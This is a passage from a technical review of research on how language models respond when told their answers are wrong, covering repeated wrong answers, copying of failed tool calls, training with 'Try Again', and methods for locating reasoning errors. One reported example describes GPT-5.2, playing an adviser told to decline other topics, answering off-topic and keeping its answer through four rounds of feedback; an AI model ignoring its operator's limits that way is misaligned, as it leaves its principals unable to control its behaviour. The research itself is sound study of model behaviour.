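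The experiments tested a bare verdict and two kinds of explanation. The verdict, as worded in the appendix, was "Your answer was incorrect. Please answer the question again." For the first kind of explanation, the model solving the problem also saw the right answer and explained its own mistake. For the second, which was the richest feedback, a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the explanation.

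With the most detailed feedback, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap amounts to eight problems. Part of the improvement comes from the intermediate results that the explanations can contain. Still, the AIME gap is consistent with the model lacking knowledge, because it could solve more problems once the explanations showed it how.

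The GPQA result is harder to explain that way. Maverick scored about 86% after ten rounds when told only whether each answer was right, although eliminating wrong options would solve every four-option question by the fourth attempt. Each of the remaining 14% of questions had only three wrong options, so at least seven of Maverick's ten attempts at each must have repeated an option it had already been told was wrong, unless the script could not read its answer.

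Maverick ran at temperature 0, which makes repeated answers more likely, but accuracy also levelled off for Claude with extended thinking, which ran at temperature 1. Most models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. On AIME, even the best model ended 15 to 25 points below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimate for a model that makes full use of the feedback.

In one study, OpenAI's o4-mini classified why Claude still got some problems wrong despite the richest feedback. The categories were feedback resistance, meaning that Claude failed to use good feedback; wrong or unclear feedback; and other causes.

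| Test | Resistance, Claude 3.7 | Resistance, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample, but the "resistance" label covers any failure to apply feedback correctly. A model that accepts the feedback and then makes a new mistake can count as resistant, as can one that ignores it. The table shows that bad feedback was seldom the main problem, but it doesn't show that Claude ignored the feedback.

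In one example of resistance, the answer key may be wrong. The MMLU question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama-4-Scout answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. This didn't match the key, so GPT-4.1 mini advised looking for an earlier crop, but Llama-4-Scout answered wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico in the 1940s, so there was good reason to keep the answer.

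Wrong labels probably don't explain most of the persistence. If they did, capable models should repeat rejected answers on the same questions, but Jiang and colleagues found that the questions differed from model to model. They also found little relation between persistence and the number of reasoning steps a problem needs. On PopQA, the popularity of the people and things in a question, measured by Wikipedia page views, made no consistent difference.

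They also rule out overconfidence, but on weaker evidence. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the first reply and found no link with final accuracy on five-digit multiplication. Most tokens in a long calculation are routine, so the average is a poor measure of the model's confidence in its final answer.

A more direct measure of confidence gives a different result. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and recorded the probability of the chosen option. The model then received advice from a fictitious second model and chose again. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, was less likely to change its answer the more confident it had been. High confidence in a wrong answer therefore remains a plausible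 reason for models to repeat it.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to stop the repetition by changing how the models sampled their answers. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but hardly improved accuracy. Adding a filter worked better. In each round, the script drew 25 answers, discarded any whose final answer had already failed, and submitted one of the rest at random. If all 25 had already failed, it submitted one of them anyway. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the target. Repetition had therefore kept some models from giving right answers they could produce, but on other problems avoiding repeats was not enough.

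### Separating the failed text from the error message

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how much of the repetition comes from leaving the failed attempt in the transcript. The study used small models acting as agents, which write tool calls (short commands that a program runs). When a call fails, agent software usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue.

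Gumaan took a call a that would fail, and compared the model's probability of writing it before and after the failure entered the transcript. A third transcript contained the same call with a neutral reply, which acknowledged it without reporting success or failure. If C is the transcript before the call, the change splits into two parts:

log P(a | C, a, error) − log P(a | C)
= [log P(a | C, a, neutral) − log P(a | C)]
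+ [log P(a | C, a, error) − log P(a | C, a, neutral)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the context, and the second is the effect of the error message. If the message worked as intended, the second would be negative and large enough to outweigh the first.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Keeping a failed call and its error message in the context made every model more likely to write the call again. Each token of the call became about 2.8 times as likely on average. The call itself accounted for 83% of the increase, and the error message accounted for the rest. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the error message lowered the probability of a repeat, but by far less than having the failed program in the context raised it.

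The failed call's average probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. At temperature 0, the models would have repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. The two smallest models would have done so in more than 40% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never would have.

Another comparison replaced the error message with a false report that the call had succeeded. On average, the models were slightly more likely to repeat the call after the error than after the false success, so telling them the call had failed did almost nothing to stop them repeating it. The length of the error message made no clear difference either, but the models were more likely to repeat the call when the message quoted it, which gave them a second copy to read.

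Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own calls at temperature 0 on 24 tasks.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error message shown | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Failure described without showing the call | 16% | 33% |
| Call and error shown, exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |
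| Failed attempt deleted | 80% | 33% |

Blocking repeated answers prevented most repeats, but the model solved no extra tasks. In one run, the model had to save a converted distance to a file and wrote the same faulty call five times. With repeats blocked, it kept the faulty call and appended pieces of the error message to it. Copying explains the repetition, but the model still failed without repeating itself because it lacked the ability to solve the tasks. The instruction not to repeat had no clear effect on repetition. The model did solve more tasks with that instruction, but the study's results do not show why.

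Deleting the failed attempt produced the most repeats because the model then received the same prompt again at temperature 0. This result conflicts with the advice in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) that clearing the transcript before every retry is "always beneficial". That advice works only at temperatures above zero. Using data on software repair, *Why Retrying Fails* also finds that treating attempts as independent overestimates success within three tries by 17.4 points. It attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the transcript, but its model omits differences in difficulty between tasks, and these alone would make later attempts less successful.

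### Larger and newer models

The copying effect Gumaan found was smaller in larger models within each family, and the study does not show whether it persists beyond 1.7 billion parameters. In coding tests by Yen and colleagues, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to its previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same program.

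A model can change its text and still keep the mistake. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 revisions on four benchmarks, and 22% satisfied none of the requests in the feedback. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was told to decline other topics. When a user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, it answered. It then received feedback that it should have declined, but in each of its four revisions it kept arguing that painting still mattered and changed only the side job it recommended. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, because declining takes no special skill. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback and passed on its fourth attempt.

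Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, separated the effect of the verdict from the effect of seeing the failed attempt. They tested two OpenAI models, gpt-5.4-mini and the larger gpt-5.4, on real bugs in Python projects. After each failure, the model started again from the original files with one of four prompts. The study measured the percentage of failures that the retry fixed.

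| What the model received | gpt-5.4-mini, 156 failures | gpt-5.4, 85 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 28 | 48 |
| A notice that an earlier attempt had failed | 31 | 41 |
| The notice and a record of the failed attempt | 43 | 58 |
| The notice and the model's own summary of the failure | 37 | 47 |

The notice alone made no significant difference to either model. Adding the record of the failed attempt raised gpt-5.4-mini's success by 12 points (95% interval 4 to 20). The gain for gpt-5.4 was similar but not statistically significant. If copying were the main effect, the record should have lowered success, as it did for the small programming models in Verma's tests. However, the record also included the failed attempt's test output, which may explain the gain.

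The record also seems to have made the models more likely to edit the code. In an earlier run with gpt-5.4-mini, 31% of plain retries changed no source file, compared with 14% of retries that included the record. Retries that edited the right file succeeded at nearly the same rate with or without the record. In that run, 63 of the 181 failures stayed unsolved under every kind of retry, which suggests that many of those bugs were beyond the model's ability.

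Reasoning models may also keep improving for longer. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept fixing programs over successive rounds of feedback from running the code, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often stopped improving after one or two rounds. The feedback included error details, so the result may not hold when models are told only whether an answer is correct.

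### Training models with "Try Again"

Training may cause some of this repetition. Liu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded answers more likely. Usually, the model gets one attempt per question and a reward if the answer is right. After this training, their model gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the questions it never solved. They saw the same tendency in other developers' models. In one 32-billion-parameter model, 78.0% of answers were distinct before reinforcement learning and 65.7% after.

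They explain this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent attempts give the same answer. If the model gives answer y with probability q(y), it is

Σ q(y)² ≥ e^(−H),

where H is the entropy of the answers in nats, a measure of how spread out they are. Training that concentrates probability on fewer answers lowers H and raises this minimum. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will repeat it in at least 81% of pairs of attempts, even if it never sees its earlier answer. This is the "strong wrong belief" explanation in mathematical form, and it needs no copying.

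Unary Feedback as Observation, a training method meant to reduce this repetition, gives the model up to five attempts per question, with "Try Again" after each wrong one. The reward for a correct answer shrinks the later it comes, and a penalty grows with the share of repeated answers. The training raised success within five attempts by up to 14% over a model trained on single attempts. On the mathematics problems used for the main tests, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from 79.7% to 88.5%. During training, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90%.

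This improvement can occur without the model getting better at finding or repairing its errors. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 60% and the right one with probability 20%. An independent second attempt succeeds 20% of the time. If the model instead rules out the rejected answer and keeps the relative odds of the others, it succeeds with probability 0.2/(1 − 0.6), or 50%. It gains 30 percentage points without re-examining any of its steps. Liu and colleagues describe the advantage as approximately "sampling without replacement".

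Some of the results fit this explanation well. On MMLU, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 85.2%, but it could have reached 100% within the five attempts just by ruling out each answer it was told was wrong.

The training also improved success on the first attempt, when there was no earlier answer to repeat, so the models had become better at solving problems in general, not just at varying their retries. Training with the feedback message gave a peak success rate over 8% higher than training with a blank message, so the models did use the message, but perhaps only as a cue to try something else.

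A comparison with five independent attempts cannot show whether the model trained with "Try Again" is better at correction or only repeats itself less, because the model trained on single attempts often gives the same answer several times in five. A fairer baseline would resample from the single-attempt model whenever it gave an answer the oracle had already rejected, until it produced a new one. If the model trained with "Try Again" still did better within five submitted answers, its advantage would have to come from more than avoiding repeats. Until someone makes that comparison, the 14% is better evidence of more varied retries than of better correction.

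### Control conditions

An experimenter can test these explanations by changing one part of the retry prompt at a time and measuring how often the model repeats its answer (k) and how often a changed answer is correct (s).

One way to test why models repeat wrong answers is to replace the failed answer with a placeholder while still telling the model that it was wrong. Repeats should become rarer if copying caused them. If the model strongly favours the wrong answer, repeats should continue, and may increase because the prompt no longer shows which answer to avoid.

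Kumaran and colleagues used this control in their latitude experiment. Seeing its first answer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted that answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

Simple copying does not fully explain this effect. In a further test, the model was asked which of two numbers was even, and it always answered correctly. The experimenters then replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time. It was therefore still processing the question, although it kept the planted answer about a quarter of the time even on this easy task.

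One test keeps the failed answer in the prompt but presents it as another person's or model's work. If the model repeats answers because it copies text from the prompt, this should change little, since the words are the same. A drop in repeats would suggest that the model favours answers that appear to be its own. *Position Matters More Than Channel* found that corrections nearly doubled when the earlier reasoning appeared as another participant's, which is some evidence for such a preference.

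A script that rejects repeated answers tests whether a model has a better answer available, whereas an instruction not to repeat an answer tests whether it can follow a clear request. If the model can answer correctly but keeps returning to a wrong answer, its success rate should rise under the script. If only its wrong answers change, it probably lacks the knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, the success rate must also beat random guessing to count as evidence that the model had the right answer available.

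One way to test why a model repeats its answers is to tell it that its right answers are wrong too. If the model gives the verdict little weight, it should keep most of its right answers. If it follows the verdict, it should abandon right and wrong answers at similar rates. If it weighs the verdict against its own evidence, it should abandon wrong answers more often than right ones.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a self-correction test on chemical reactions. Models abandoned 22% to 32% of their right answers when told those answers were wrong, but corrected only about 6% of their wrong answers when told the same thing. The paper concludes that the models treated the verdict as an instruction to change the answer. Confirming this would also require knowing how often they replaced one wrong answer with another.

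The latitude experiment gives stronger evidence that models don't distrust advice in general. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as probability theory would justify. Even when the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, no better than chance between two options, the model usually switched answers if its confidence was below about 77%.

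False verdicts do less damage when a model does not have to commit to its latest answer. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) tested reasoning models that were told every answer was incorrect. A selective majority vote over their attempts still raised accuracy by an average of 2.3% on GPQA's hardest subset. The paper attributes 47.7% of the wrong-to-right changes it analyzed to the feedback. More than half of these apparent corrections therefore had some other cause, which is another reason to include fresh attempts alongside these controls.

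## Whether models can find the error once they know there is one

A model told that its solution is incorrect still has to determine how much of it to discard. If it keeps the faulty step, everything it writes next will build on the same mistake, whereas going back too far loses some correct work but can still lead to the right answer. Some experimenters tell the model where the error is and measure what it does next. Others give only the verdict and record which step the model identifies as wrong.

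### When the experimenter supplies the location

Tyen and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, holds 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model, each labelled with its first mistake or as having none. The five tasks are sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, logic puzzles, arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets in the right order. At least three people checked every solution for the first four tasks, and a program did most of the labelling for the brackets task. The annotators almost always agreed, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

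In one example, the model sorts "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Step 4 leaves "hypochlorite" out of the ordering, but step 5 puts it back and gives the right list. An oracle that checks only the answer would accept this solution, but the dataset marks step 4 as a mistake.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, getting 52.87% right when it judged each step in a separate call. When it reasoned before judging each step, it scored 90.67% on the swapped objects but only 10.33% on the logic puzzles. PaLM 2 Unicorn, which had written the solutions, never scored above 24.65% overall.

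The paper's title concludes from this that language models cannot find reasoning errors, but the models were not told whether a solution contained one. They could fail by not detecting an error at all or by reporting one in a correct solution. With an oracle, a model has already been told that its answer is wrong, so GPT-4's 52.87% does not measure how well it could locate the error in that setting.

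Tyen and colleagues tested correction by giving PaLM 2 Unicorn the true location of the first mistake, through a procedure they call backtracking. A script cut the solution just before the mistake and had the model write that step again at temperature 1, with up to eight tries to produce a different step. The model then finished the solution at temperature 0. As a control, the script did the same from a random location. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right.

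| Task | Average number of steps | Recovery from the true location | Recovery from a random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Swapped objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Over all five tasks, the model corrected about 403 of 1,524 wrong answers (26%) when given the true location of the error and 190 (12%) when given a random one, so the true location helped a lot. This only partly supports Tyen and colleagues' inference that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction, because nearly three-quarters of the answers stayed wrong even when the model had the true location. However, the model had only one retry, and more would have corrected some of the remaining answers.

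Some of those answers could not have improved because they had no marked mistake to go back to. On the arithmetic task, 255 solutions had a wrong answer but only 238 had a marked mistake, so this was true of at least 17. The script also sent back right answers whose reasoning had a marked mistake, which an oracle that checks answers would not have done. Up to 11% of the right answers on a task became wrong as a result.

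In a simulation, Tyen and colleagues replaced some of the true error locations with wrong ones. On most tasks, backtracking corrected more answers than it spoiled once 60% to 70% of the locations were right. They also tested a small classifier on each of five tasks after training it on the other four. It located errors better than PaLM 2 Unicorn on four of the five tasks, but its best score was 38%.

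### What a correct beginning gives away

Samanta and colleagues give little weight to recovery from a known error location because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the ability to solve the problem. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds 35% of the time when starting from scratch. If a script hands it five correct steps, it succeeds 59% of the time because it has fewer steps left, even though it has learned nothing from its mistake.

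The real advantage is probably smaller, because the step that went wrong is likely to be a hard one, and the model still has to solve it. The random-location control doesn't resolve the objection either. It shows that where the cut is made matters, which would be true of any model that builds on its earlier steps.

On this view, tests should measure how well a model chooses where to cut. If the error in the ten-step example is in step 6, cutting too early, at step 1, lowers the chance of success from 59% to 35%. Cutting too late, at step 7, keeps the error, and the model then succeeds only if a later step happens to undo it.

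### Thought-ICS, step by step

Thought-ICS is short for Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts. Samanta and colleagues designed it so that the model chooses the cut itself. With an oracle, it works as follows:

1. The model writes its solution one "thought" at a time. The prompt asks for a single observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph. A script stops the model at each paragraph break, then calls it again with everything written so far.
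2. The oracle checks the final answer. If it is right, the run ends.
3. If it is wrong, the script numbers the thoughts and tells the model that the answer is incorrect, so at least one step must contain an error. The model has to name one step without solving the problem again. The prompt asks for the step where the reasoning went off course, "not just the symptom".
4. The script deletes that step and everything after it.
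5. The model continues from the remaining steps, and the new answer goes to the oracle. The loop allows up to ten rounds of correction.

In the fifth step, the model receives the same prompt as at the start. The verdict affects only where the script cuts, and the model sees neither the verdict nor the deleted steps. It therefore can't copy from those steps the way Gumaan's small models copied their failed calls, but it also can't rule out answers the oracle has already rejected.

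The paper illustrates the loop with a geometry problem in which Qwen2.5-32B has to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. The model correctly works out that the lines run in the direction (2, −9, −2) and that the vector (−8, 7, 5) joins a point on one to a point on the other. In step 3, it sets out to measure how far this joining vector extends along some vector perpendicular to the lines. But infinitely many directions in space are perpendicular to a line, and the result depends on which one the model picks. In step 4 it picks one, and it ends up with a distance of about 3.65 instead of the correct answer, 7.

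After the oracle rejects 3.65, the model marks step 4 as wrong, so the script keeps step 3, which contains the flawed plan. The model then picks a different vector and gets about 6.40, which is also wrong. This time it marks step 3 as wrong. With that step removed, it switches to a standard formula for the distance from a point to a line and gets 7.

The example shows why the location matters, but it is weak evidence that the model understood its mistake. A script that moved the cut back one step after every failure would also have gone from step 4 to step 3.

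The main comparison is with a method called Token-ICS, in which the model quotes the passage where its error begins, and the script searches the solution for those exact words and cuts there. If the model misquotes the passage, the script can't make the cut and the round is lost. In Thought-ICS, a round is lost only if the model fails to give a valid step number.

### How often the model goes back far enough

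Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters: three from Meta's Llama 3 family, three from Qwen 2.5, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used six benchmarks. Three are competition mathematics with free-form answers (AMC23, AIME and the hardest level of MATH-500), and three are multiple choice (MathQA, CommonSenseQA and GPQA). They used 100 problems from each benchmark except AMC23, which has 40.

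GPT-OSS normally reasons in a separate block before it replies. The experimenters left that block empty so that every step would appear in the solution. Its scores therefore don't represent normal use.

The paper appeared in February 2026, and Samanta and colleagues reran the experiments for a version dated December 2, 2026. In the new version, both methods start from the same first answers, which the model writes one thought at a time.

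They call the part of a solution kept after the cut a clean prefix if it stops before the first wrong step, and an erroneous prefix if it includes that step.

| | Thought-ICS | Token-ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prefixes, all models | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Range across the eight models | 36% to 90% | 17% to 67% |
| No usable location | 0.8% | 26.9% |

Models told that their answer is wrong often go back far enough, and larger models do so more reliably. More than a quarter of the Token-ICS attempts failed to produce a location. If the clean-prefix rates count those failures in the total, as the paper's charts suggest, then among cases with a location, Thought-ICS produced clean prefixes about 66% of the time and Token-ICS about 65%. The gap between the two methods would then come almost entirely from the models' trouble quoting their own text exactly.

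That average combines two patterns, and among models with at least 14 billion parameters, Token-ICS more often placed the cut too late. The numbered steps may therefore help larger models find the error as well as report it. Samanta and colleagues credit the way the solution was written, with a deliberate decision at each step. But both methods now begin with the same solution, so at least in the first round, the model examines the same reasoning, and the only difference is whether it replies with a number or a quotation.

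Checking only for a clean prefix can also overstate how well a model locates errors, since any cut before the error counts. A model that always chose step 1 would score 100% without locating any errors, and it would start over each time. Samanta and colleagues therefore measured how many steps separated the model's choice from the reference location. Most of the larger models' choices fell at or near the reference, while the smaller models tended to choose too late.

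Random guessing would also score fairly high. If a solution has ten steps and the first error is in step 4, a step picked at random has a 40% chance of having no errors before it. The weakest model's 36% may therefore be no better than chance, while 90% is well beyond what random guessing could achieve unless nearly all the errors came at the end.

The reference locations for these errors come from three Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, rather than from human annotators. Each model named the first wrong step. If at least two agreed, their choice became the reference, and otherwise the script took the middle of the three steps. All three named the same step in 68% of cases, were within one step of each other in 79%, and within two in 86%. This is reasonable agreement, but models from one developer may make the same mistakes, so all three can agree on the wrong step. Samanta and colleagues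 therefore present the rates as a comparison of the two methods, not as absolute accuracy.

### What better localization would add

On average, the model was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer from a clean prefix as from an erroneous one. We can use this ratio in the formula from the baker's problem, where the chance of recovery under an oracle is f × c + (1 − f) × e. Here f is the probability of going back far enough, c is the chance of success from there, and e is the chance of success with the error still in place. For Thought-ICS, f is about 0.655 and c is 2.7 times e.

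Counting the 0.8% of failed localizations as failed corrections, a retry succeeds with probability

0.655 × 2.7e + 0.337 × e ≈ 2.1e.

With perfect localization, the retry success rate would be 2.7e, or about 28% higher. If 20 of every 100 retries succeed now, about 26 would then. Most would still fail, because the model often can't finish the problem correctly even from a clean start.

The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the problems on which the model cuts too late are as solvable as the others. They may well be harder, since a model that doesn't understand a problem will struggle both to find its error and to solve what is left. The figure of 2.7 is doubtful for the same reason, since it compares different problems as well as different cuts. To measure the effect of the cut alone, an experimenter would have to cut the same wrong solution at the model's chosen step,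 the reference step and a random step, and let the model continue several times from each.

Hard problems also count more than once. A problem the model solves on its first retry contributes one localization, while one it never solves can contribute ten.

### How much of the gain is correction

The February version reported that Thought-ICS with an oracle raised accuracy by 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Much of that gain came before any correction, because writing one thought at a time had already improved many of the first answers.

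The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B on AIME. It scored 24% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 65% when it wrote one thought at a time, before any correction. The correction loop then raised its score to 70%, so correction accounted for 5 points of the 46-point gain.

Since the December version starts every method from the same first answer, this problem no longer arises. The gain is now 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-OSS-120B's results on 100 AIME problems look like this:

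| Method | Oracle used | Score | Wrong first answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | No | 32% | – |
| Majority vote over ten answers | No | 43% | – |
| Token-ICS | Yes | 50% | 18 of 68 (26%) |
| Thought-ICS | Yes | 59% | 27 of 68 (40%) |

All 27 points here come from correction, if "correction" means anything that turns a wrong answer into a right one. The 95% Wilson intervals for the recovery rates are 17% to 38% for Token-ICS and 29% to 52% for Thought-ICS. They overlap, but both methods retried the same problems, so a paired test could be more decisive. If Thought-ICS recovered every problem that Token-ICS did plus nine more, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If instead Thought-ICS alone recovered 14 problems and Token-ICS alone recovered 5, equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

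Token-ICS also produced fewer new answers. Across all models, more than a quarter of its rounds ended without one. Under an oracle, each new answer is another chance to be right, so having fewer of them may explain part of Token-ICS's nine-point deficit.

The majority vote is a weak baseline here, as it was on the Game of 24, because it gets no help from the oracle, while the correction loop can submit up to eleven answers. An oracle choosing from GPT-OSS-120B's ten answers would have scored at least 43%, but the published figures don't show whether it would have reached 59%.

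Running the same loop with the cut always at step 1 would provide the missing baseline, because the model would start again each time with the same prompt, oracle and number of tries. If the model did better when it chose the cut itself, the advantage would have to come from keeping part of the old solution. Thought-ICS shows that models can often place the cut before the error, but without this baseline it doesn't show that doing so works better than starting again.

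The multiple-choice results are even weaker evidence about correction. The loop allows ten retries, which is more than enough for a guesser who never repeats a rejected option to get every question right, so no model could score higher than this guesser. These questions make up 300 of the 540 problems, so they strongly affect the averages.

A guesser that forgets its rejected answers is a fairer comparison, because the model doesn't see its own either. Picking at random each time, this guesser would correct 94% of wrong answers within ten retries on four-option questions like GPQA's and 89% on five-option questions. The highest GPQA score after correction in the February version was 79%, again from GPT-OSS-120B, which had started at 45%. The guesser would have reached 97% from the same start. A rise on these questions is therefore no evidence that the model found its error, though scoring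 below the guesser doesn't mean that the model reasons worse than chance, since the guesser doesn't have to reach its answers by reasoning.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

The localization prompt in Thought-ICS instructs the model to find the step that derailed the reasoning and to stop at the first step it cannot justify, which may not be the same step. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the same wording to find steps to return to in training, where the aim is to work out which part of a solution is to blame.

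*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives a physics example in which asking for the earliest error and asking for the error that caused the wrong answer lead to different steps. The problem states that a body falls from a height R. Step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and later steps use that value consistently. Step 7 makes a separate mistake about relative displacement, and that mistake determines the final number. The annotators mark step 2, because their rule is to choose the earliest false statement whether or not it caused the wrong answer. A model that picks step 7 would therefore be scored as locating the error too late, even though it found the cause of the wrong answer.

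For backtracking, the annotators' rule is safer, since cutting the solution at step 2 removes both mistakes. But it can discard good work if the early slip had no effect on the answer. The annotators' labels also allow for a wrong answer with no clearly locatable error, like the arithmetic solutions with no marked mistake in BIG-Bench Mistake. In such a case, a prompt that forces the model to name exactly one step has no correct answer.

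An error can occur many steps before its first visible effect. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a person using a visual tool to trace a wrong answer back through a 97-step solution. The tool marked the answer as "polluted" by an earlier mistake and highlighted the steps the answer depended on, which led her to the original mistake.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to automate this kind of search. They argue that a checker that reads forwards and stops at the first suspicious step will often stop too late, because a wrong step can look plausible until something later conflicts with it. Their method, PRO, has a language model check whether each step is supported by the problem and the earlier steps, and whether the next step can build on it. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model breaks that part of the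 solution into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five steps where the error could have started, rewrites each one, and checks whether the conflict disappears before choosing one of them as the source.

PRO was tested on 400 GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first error. The table gives the share of faulty solutions in which each model found the marked step. GoV, the forward-only method, checks one block of reasoning after another.

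| Model doing the checking | Reads the whole solution at once | Forward only | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 71.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 68.6% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.7% | 79.7% | 80.7% |

Looking ahead clearly helped one model but helped the others little or not at all. The advantage was larger on a task made of sums that build on earlier sums, where half of the solutions contained a planted error. Looking for the error's origin helped more as the chain grew longer, though both methods got much worse. As the problem size rose from 2 to 8, Llama's score fell from 99.4% to 46.6% with the forward-only method and from 98.4% to 56.5% with PRO.

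Errors in medical reasoning were harder still to find. On 450 solutions, some with planted errors, PRO found between 27.1% and 42.2% of the errors, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues explain that a statement can be medically plausible in itself even when an earlier decision has put the diagnosis on the wrong path. Strong results at locating errors in school arithmetic are therefore a poor guide to results in other subjects.

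As in the 2023 test, these models had to allow for the possibility that a solution contained no error. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 80.7% on whole solutions, but it wrongly found errors in 21% of the correct ones, compared with 5% under PRO. On the medical solutions it found more errors by reading the whole text than with PRO (44.9% against 42.2%), but it also rejected two-thirds of the correct ones. Without an oracle, false alarms like these could lead a model to change right answers to wrong ones. An oracle that has already accepted the right answers removes most of that risk, so a strong model in an oracle test may locate errors just as well by reading its whole solution once.

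## Replacing the oracle with the model's own judgement

An oracle test measures how many errors a model can repair once a perfect checker has found them. To learn how the model does without the checker, an experimenter can run the same revision procedure on the same first answers and let the model decide which are wrong. If nothing else changes, the drop in final accuracy is due to the model misjudging some of its answers.

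In the cleanest version, a script collects and saves one revision of every first answer, right or wrong, from a reviser that never sees the verdict. If the verdict on a first answer is "wrong", the revision becomes the final answer. Otherwise the first answer stands. The experimenter can then compare the oracle's verdicts, the model's own verdicts and random verdicts using the same saved revisions.

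If the model sees the verdict, the comparison depends on it revising the same way under both conditions, but it may act on an outside "incorrect" more readily than on its own doubts. If it explains why it rejected an answer, the explanation may also steer the revision toward the faulty step or away from it.

In a loop with several rounds, the oracle also judges the revisions. It stops the loop at the first right answer, whereas the model may reject that answer and continue. The gap between the two conditions therefore also includes the benefit of having a perfect judge pick from all the attempts.

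### Recall, specificity and the break-even point

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the model flags as wrong (d in the formula for the baker's problem). Specificity is the share of right answers that it leaves alone. An oracle scores 100% on both.

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, c the chance that a flagged wrong answer ends up right, and b the chance that a flagged right answer ends up wrong. Revision adds (1 − a) · recall · c to the accuracy and takes away a · (1 − specificity) · b, so it helps only if

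(1 − a) · recall · c > a · (1 − specificity) · b.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, and that recall is 60%, specificity 90%, c 40% and b 50%.

| | Wrong at first | Right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 | 800 |
| Flagged as wrong | 120 | 80 |
| Changed by revision | 48 become right | 40 become wrong |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 80.8%. With an oracle, the same reviser would fix 80 of the 200 errors and reach 88%. Imperfect detection accounts for the 7.2-point difference, with 3.2 points from missed errors and 4 from false alarms. The 3.2 figure holds only if the missed errors are as easy to fix as the flagged ones.

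Dividing the condition through gives

recall / (1 − specificity) > [a / (1 − a)] × [b / c].

In the example, the model flags wrong answers at 6 times the rate of right ones, and it needs a ratio above 5 to improve its accuracy. If it started at 90% accuracy, it would need a ratio above 11.25, and flagging at the same rates would lower its accuracy to 87.9%.

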